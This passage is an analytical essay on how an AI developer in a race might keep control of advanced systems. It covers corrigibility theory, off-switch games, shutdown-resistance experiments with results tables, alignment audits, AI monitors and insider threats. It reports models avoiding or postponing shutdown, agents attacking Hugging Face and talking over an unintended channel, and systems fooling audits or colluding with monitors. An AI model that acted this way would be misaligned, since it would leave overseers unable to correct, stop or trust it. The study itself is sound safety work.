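Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months might be decisive in a fast intelligence explosion, because a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. Katzke and Futerman point out that such speed also leaves little time for safety work. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore requires the developer to stop when each month of its lead matters most.

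Suppose again that the explosion takes five months at full speed, and that the rival starts its own seven months after the leader. If neither stops, the leader finishes in month 5 and the rival in month 12. If the leader stops for six months, it finishes in month 11, only one month ahead. If the rival then takes fewer precautions and needs only three months, it finishes in month 10, a month before the leader.

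Using a lead for safety also leaves less of it for dominance. Aschenbrenner wants the lead to provide both a margin for safety and the power to enforce rules on other countries, but a leader that uses six months of a seven-month lead for safety may have too little left to enforce anything. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead has to cover, by how much and for how long. Without at least approximate answers, a developer that plans to spend its lead on safety can't know how much of it to keep.

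A developer could use its lead to stop early, before the explosion starts, or save it for later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the conclusion that states should race, set out two reasons that advocates of racing give for thinking that alignment research depends on advanced models. The first is that researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weak ones may not carry over. The second is that powerful systems could do some of the research themselves. Both reasons favour saving the lead for later, as does Amodei's comparison with bacteria. But the later a developer stops, the more it has to rely on research by systems it doesn't yet know how to trust. A misaligned system asked to align its successor could pass on its own objectives.

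Amodei's November essay names three things that determine whether a developer loses control of a model: how carefully it trains the model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it is willing or obliged to hold the model back when something looks wrong. Much of the value of looking inside a model depends on being willing or obliged to hold it back. Suppose a company can reliably detect hidden objectives in models up to a certain level of ability. It is safe as long as it builds nothing above that level. If competition forces it to go further, it will soon be building models that its methods can't check. A warning from those methods also won't help if the company deploys the model anyway.

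Safety research can still be useful to a company that can't stop. Better training could make its systems less likely to be misaligned, however fast it develops them, and clear evidence of danger might persuade a government to make every developer stop. But a company that expects to use its lead for testing should decide beforehand which result would make it stop, and for how long.

OpenAI's earlier promise to devote computing power to safety is a discouraging precedent. The company planned to build an automated alignment researcher and promised the team responsible 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured, which is close to what Aschenbrenner recommends. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it broke the promise.

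### What the leaders did in 2026

OpenAI showed in 2026 that a leading company can stop for a while. It paused training after its agents' attacks, and in September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Parrack estimates that forced pauses, failed training runs and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and argues that a steadier pace that avoided such setbacks might have been no slower overall.

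These pauses followed failures that developers could not ignore. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Spending a lead on safety is harder because the developer must stop while the system appears to be working well. A misaligned system that waited to defect would cause no earlier incident to prompt a pause.

Anthropic has voluntarily started to slow down, but not by much. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and, according to Lifland, delayed a pre-training run by six weeks. Lifland's group has estimated how much each measure would delay two milestones.

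| | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **Waiting 60–90 days** | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| **Waiting 14 days** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median estimates from a model whose results are very uncertain. They assume the waiting periods stay in force for as long as progress is rapid. The estimate for the longer waiting period also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The six-week delay in pre-training would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continued. Lifland thinks this slightly understates the effect. He wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does, so he has a reason to find its measures inadequate. But even if the true effects were several times larger, Anthropic's own steps would fall well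 short of the year or two Amodei hopes for.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei wants the law to require independent evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. This only partly meets Karpf's objection, because evaluators can report whether a company keeps its promises but can't require it to promise more.

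The American government has shown little interest in using its lead for safety. The day after Amodei published his September essay, Trump dismissed calls to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Laurie Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. Sacks similarly concludes from his estimate of six to nine months that "every month counts". Later in September, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and issued a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. Neither measure slows AI development, though both might make it easier to agree on a slowdown later.

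Chen reports that China's state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and claimed that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but its reaction shows a problem with Amodei's plan. The measures that protect an American slowdown look to China like an attempt to win, so they may make China less willing to join the global coordination that is the plan's third step.

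Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough to justify slowing down for safety. Several people in Washington told Qian that a larger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but nobody could say how large. People who think China is catching up point to its researchers, electricity and data, even though its models have consistently lagged. Qian replies that 87 of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025, and that plentiful electricity can't substitute for advanced chips. These replies are persuasive about the next few years, but they don't prove that American officials would refuse to slow down with a two-year lead, which they have never had. An official who wanted to show that the lead was for safety could say in advance how many months would be enough.

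## Conditions under which the developer keeps control

Extra time is useful to a developer only if it can use that time to secure control over the system. A system with the wrong objectives might still accept correction, or be too weak to resist it. The developer might also detect the system's disloyalty and stop it, which requires a reliable test and an organisation willing to act on the result. Any of these would let the developer keep control despite the misalignment, but a race makes each harder to achieve.

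### A system that accepts correction

The best protection would be a system that shares its developer's aims, but under premise 1 the developer can't count on that. A more modest goal is a corrigible system. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and keeps any new systems it creates correctable. Even if such a system had badly wrong objectives, its developer could still fix them.

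Soares and colleagues study the simplest kind of correction, a button that shuts the system down. They want the system to stop when someone presses the button, and not to prevent or cause the press. Any successors it builds should also obey the button, and it should otherwise do its job well.

These five requirements are hard to meet together. Suppose the system gets 100 points for doing its job and 50 for shutting down when someone presses its shutdown button, and the chance of a press is 40%. Its expected score is 80. If deceiving its programmers would cut the chance of a press to 10%, its expected score would rise to 95, so it would have a reason to deceive them. If shutting down earned 150 points instead, it would have a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

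Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, proposed removing both incentives by giving the system, after a press, whatever it would have expected to earn if nobody had pressed the button. Soares and colleagues show that this creates new problems. Suppose the system gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it can expect 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the compensation for a press rises to 10, and the system gets 10 either way. A more powerful system could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they went badly. It also wouldn't give up even the smallest reward to make the machines it builds obey the button, because the compensation cancels anything it would lose by neglecting them.

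Penalties for deception are no better, since they give the system a reason to look for tricks that the definition of deception misses. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. They wanted a system with no incentive to deceive, and concluded that nobody knew how to design one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can satisfy all five requirements across a class of environments in which the system can switch itself off or tamper with its reward. A designer could instead score safety and performance separately and always give safety priority, but would still have to train a network to follow that priority.

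In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that apply to a wider range of agents. First, under fairly ordinary conditions, an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. Second, agents that distinguish between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Third, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether the button is pressed later. Suppose an agent would lose 100 points if it were shut down five steps from now. If each step of delay halves the value of a point, the agent will give up to about 3 points now to prevent the shutdown. If each step reduces the value by only 1%, it will give up to about 95. A racing government would want a system that can plan years ahead, and such a system would have the most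 reason to protect itself.

Some researchers have tried to design agents that escape these theorems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between short and long lives. The agents collect coins in a small grid and can press a button to make the game last longer. They choose more or less at random between a short game and a long one, and collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they have. Thorstad objects that choosing at random can waste a great deal. If a long game offered ten coins and a short one offered one, an ordinary agent would get ten, while one of these agents would average 5.5. A developer with a close rival would be reluctant to accept such a loss.

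*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving a system the goal of being shut down. If the system escaped control, it would shut itself down. But if it couldn't do that, it might frighten or manipulate people into shutting it down, a danger Soares and colleagues saw in giving a system a large reward for shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious.

Thorstad thinks writers on the subject exaggerate the difficulty. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to, because the command changes what the dog prefers to do. Likewise, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that something terrible may happen if the AI carries on, and an AI that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thornley's theorems assume that an agent cares about the consequences of interfering with the shutdown button but not about the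 interference itself. Thorstad doubts this would be true of an agent that had just been asked to stop. An imperfectly aligned system might not always do what people want, but he considers such a system very different from one that would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

Thorstad's criticism is strong against its target, arguments about human extinction. But a developer in a race can lose its advantage through a much smaller failure. If a system ignored an order to stop and sent its own code to a rival, the developer would lose control of it. Thorstad's reply also assumes that the system trusts the judgement of the people giving the order.

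### Deferring out of uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) centred their model in *The Off-Switch Game* on that trust. The AI in it tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A well-informed human will allow the action only if it is worth +10, so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The AI leaves its off-switch alone because her decision gives it information it needs.

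The next table varies what the AI believes and how often the human makes the wrong decision.

| The AI's belief | Human errors | Act at once | Switch off | Let the human decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20** | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| **60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20** | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| **60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20** | 50% | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| **Certain of +10** | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
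| **Certain of +10** | 20% | 10 | 0 | 8 |

An AI that is certain of its aims gains nothing by letting a human decide whether to switch it off, and it does better to disable the switch if the human might make a mistake. An uncertain AI will still defer to a human who makes many mistakes, but not to one whose decisions are no better than a coin toss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

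When the AI's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from letting the human decide is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which π rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the AI's best guess. Greater uncertainty in the AI makes the first term larger, and a stronger opinion about the action makes the second larger. But a developer can't just make its system as uncertain as possible, because a system with too little confidence in its estimates chooses badly, and the resulting loss grows with the number of options it has.

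Neth (2025) gives an example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* in which an AI has only a very weak reason to defer. Rob, an AI assistant, thinks a hotel booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to his user Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If Rob misheard more than about 1.2% of Alice's answers, he would do better not to ask. Neth also doubts that an AI would always value information. An AI that gives special weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Perfect updating on new evidence can also take more computation than any machine has, and an AI that might draw the wrong conclusion from an answer can have a good reason not to ask for one.

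Later versions of the game treat human error more generally. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and irrationality, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human's rationality is limited, an AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an AI may avoid being switched off even when the human is perfectly rational, because it knows things that she doesn't. Suppose the AI in the first example has discovered that the action is worth +10, but the human still knows only the odds and can't verify what the AI tells her. She calculates an average of −2, so she sensibly switches it off. The AI therefore gets 0 if it lets her decide and +10 if it goes ahead. A government would often be in her position if it built an AI to understand war better than any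 general.

In all these games, the AI's objective is already to do what is best for the human. A human's objection gives no useful information to a misaligned system whose only objective is to compute more digits of π. Uncertainty about how to achieve a mistaken goal doesn't make a system accept correction either. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but isn't sure how. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The off-switch game is therefore a good reason to train systems to be uncertain about what people want, but it offers no protection if training produces a different objective.

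### What current models do when told to stop

Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely when told exactly how to shut themselves down. Thorstad reasonably concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the resistance, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutting down mattered more.

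In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) removed another source of confusion by letting each model check a digital signature to see whether a shutdown request came from its real operator. They inserted the requests into recordings of software work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests based on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% of those based on another, and 1.4% of those based on real developers' sessions.

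The next table shows results from the programming tasks with the highest failure rate. The last column shows how often each model obeyed a false, unsigned shutdown order that the researchers had hidden in a file or database.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.8 27B** | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
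| **Kimi K3** | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| **Grok 4.6** | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| **Fable 5** | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A system that stops for anyone is easy to correct but also easy to sabotage. If a military AI halted whenever it read an order to stop, an enemy could disable it by planting one. A state in a race therefore has a reason to make its systems hard to stop. Checking that each stop order has a valid signature largely removes that reason, provided that the system uses the check and nobody steals the signing key.

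Some models kept working after confirming that a request to stop was genuine. In the real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after a successful check. Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". In another test, it was told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, but it decided to work faster.

These results are encouraging for everyday work, where most models nearly always stop if they can verify the order. The failures look like a much milder form of the attachment to a task that drove the July attack on Hugging Face. But a model loses very little by abandoning a programming task, so the tests can't show what a system would do if it had a long-term objective and expected shutdown to end its chance of achieving it.

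### Telling a loyal system from a patient one

A developer that can't be sure its system is corrigible might still discover that the system is disloyal before it acts. In an alignment audit, investigators search a model for objectives that its developer didn't intend. They can test it in invented situations, read its chain of thought, or use interpretability methods, which examine the network's internal activity for signs of what it represents and aims at.

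Suppose one system in five is disloyal, and an audit catches 90% of disloyal systems while wrongly accusing 5% of loyal ones. A system that passes has a 2.6% chance of being disloyal. If half of the disloyal systems recognise the audit and behave well during it, the audit catches only 45% of them, and that chance rises to 12.6%. Repeating the audit doesn't solve this. Three independent audits would miss only one disloyal system in a thousand if no system recognised them, but a system that can recognise one audit can probably recognise the other two.

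More realistic tests would help. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were significantly less likely to recognise a test built from real developers' conversations than one built from standard benchmarks. Developers could build audits from records of how people use their systems, but no such record exists of the situation that matters most, where a system has a real opportunity to take control from a government. That situation would be hard to imitate convincingly, and a capable system might have good reason to doubt that anyone would give it such an opportunity by accident.

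Reading a model's reasoning avoids some of this difficulty if the model writes its reasons down, as OpenAI's agents did in July, but models often give none. In one of the sets of programming tasks that Biyani and colleagues used, 52% of the responses that failed to stop contained no justification. In 77% of the failures without a signature check, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. A monitor that checked only for open refusals would have missed these failures. Biyani and colleagues also caution that a model's stated reason doesn't establish its underlying motive.

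Developers can also damage their own evidence. If a company penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to stop writing it down while continuing to act on it. Soares and colleagues raised this objection to penalties for deception. A company could keep some of its detection methods out of training so that models never learn to satisfy them. But when a detector finds a fault shortly before a deadline, the quickest remedy is to train the model until the detector stops finding it.

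Interpretability has the advantage of not relying on what a model writes, but investigators still have to know what disloyalty looks like inside a network. They can practise on models that colleagues have deliberately given a hidden objective. However, an objective that arises by accident may look quite different, and nobody can tell the investigators whether they have identified it correctly.

False alarms are another problem. If only 2% of systems were disloyal, 73% of those flagged by an audit with the original accuracy would be loyal. A developer could then dismiss an alarm as probably false, and would have a strong reason to do so if a rival were close behind. To tell whether the alarm was real, the developer would need a second kind of evidence and enough time to collect it.

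### Staying within reach of supervision

A developer doesn't need to know a system's objectives if the system can't act on them. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't stop them. A developer that builds only systems weak enough for its staff to supervise is in a similar position, though holding back uses up the lead discussed earlier.

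People can sometimes supervise a system that is much more capable than they are, because checking an answer may be easier than finding it. Someone who could never have discovered a proof can run software that checks every step. A chemist can test a new material without understanding how an AI found it. But nobody can test advice on how to deter a nuclear rival until the rival responds. Supervision is therefore likely to fail first in strategy and diplomacy, where a government in an AI race most wants help.

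The amount of work matters as well as its difficulty. Suppose a system writes a million lines of code a day and engineers check a random 1% of them. Its chance of success is 99% if it needs to get one malicious line through, and about 37% if it needs to get 100 separate ones through. The engineers could slow the system down enough to read everything, but they would lose much of the speed that made it valuable.

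Developers can instead use one AI to check another, but the monitor's honesty can matter far more than its accuracy. Suppose a monitor detects each forbidden step 80% of the time and a takeover requires five such steps. If the monitor is honest, the chance that it misses all five is about 0.03%. If there is a 10% chance that the monitor is secretly colluding with the system, the takeover has at least a 10% chance of going undetected, even if it requires 50 steps.

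Copies of the same model are poor monitors of one another because a disloyal objective in one is likely to be in all of them. In the July incident, hardly any of OpenAI's agents considered reporting the others.

A monitor from another company might be more independent, but companies train their models on much of the same text, and two systems with different objectives could still gain by making a deal. An older, weaker model is easier to trust because it is less able to carry out a plot, but a stronger system can deceive it more easily. Developers can plant violations to see whether a monitor reports them. This catches a careless monitor but might miss one that can tell planted violations from real ones. Developers can also cut the connections between systems, but some connections are easy to overlook. OpenAI's agents, for example, communicated through a service that nobody had intended for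 that purpose.

Using AIs to check each other is most useful while people still understand enough to settle a dispute between the AIs. If one system accuses another of hiding a flaw in a weapon design, a developer that can no longer judge which is right has to trust one of them.

### Stopping in time

Detecting disloyalty protects the developer only if someone then stops the system. A safety case can make that easier. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular step, such as training a larger model. For an advanced AI, the developer might argue that the system couldn't escape control, that monitors would catch it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try.

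A safety case requires the people who want to continue a project to show that it is safe, so a lack of evidence counts against continuing. Without one, anyone who wants to stop the project has to show that it is dangerous, and a system that waits to defect gives them little evidence. The developer should make the case before training, because a system can defect inside the company long before its release. The system doesn't exist before training, so the argument has to rely on earlier models. The developer would need to revise it as training proceeds and name in advance the results that would invalidate it.

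A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in finding it convincing. Outside evaluators can look for weak points if they can see the training records and internal models as well as the finished product. They also need a way to force a halt when they object, which the evaluators at Anthropic don't have.

An organisation may also have very little time to respond. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three days after they rebuilt their message board. Even if someone had noticed the board at once, a committee required to meet within a week could have met four days after the attack began. To respond faster, a developer would have to decide beforehand who can halt a run without permission, and protect anyone who does so over a false alarm.

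An AI system also becomes harder to shut down as it does more. Soares and colleagues note that an AI on a single computer could save its work and turn off the power, but an AI in charge of heavy machinery might injure people if it let go of the controls immediately. Parts of the system might have to keep running for days to dismantle what it had started. A country that relied on one system to run its power grid and air defences might not dare to switch it off, even with good evidence of disloyalty. It would need people or simpler programs that could take over, and regular practice in handing control to them.

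### Whose orders the system obeys

A developer is always a group of people. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, the model recognises its operator by a digital key, so anyone who holds the key can give it a valid order. If a few employees copied the key, the company would lose control of the system even if it were perfectly corrigible. The same would be true of a government whose security service answered only to its own chief. In terms of premise 4, a handful of insiders would hold the advantage, rather than the state or the AI.

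Insiders could also train a system to be secretly loyal to them. This is in some ways easier to detect than an accidental objective, since people who tamper with training may leave records and may have to recruit colleagues. But the insiders may know which audits the system will face, and can train it to pass them. If they run the audits themselves, they could give the company an honest-looking report about a system that no longer serves it.

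Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. This conflicts with full corrigibility. A system that can reject an order to support a coup has to judge which orders are legitimate, and it might wrongly reject a legitimate order to retrain it. One compromise would let the system refuse to act but require it to stop when told. Conspirators could then switch it off, but they couldn't make it fight for them unless they could retrain it first.

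A race leaves little time to work out such rules. Katzke and Futerman expect a racing project to be fast, secret and closed to public input, so the few people in charge would face little scrutiny while they decided whom the system should obey. Katzke and Futerman suggest that if no effective limits on those people were possible, the best remaining outcome might be enlightened despotism. A democracy could therefore cease to be one even if it beat its authoritarian rival and kept complete technical control of its system.

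Dividing authority over the system would make it harder for any single group to turn it to its own purposes. A company, a regulator and a court could each hold a key. Any one of them could stop the system if the others went too far, but changing its objectives would require all three. However, a spy who stole one key could switch the system off in the middle of a war, so a government racing for a military advantage would probably want fewer keyholders.
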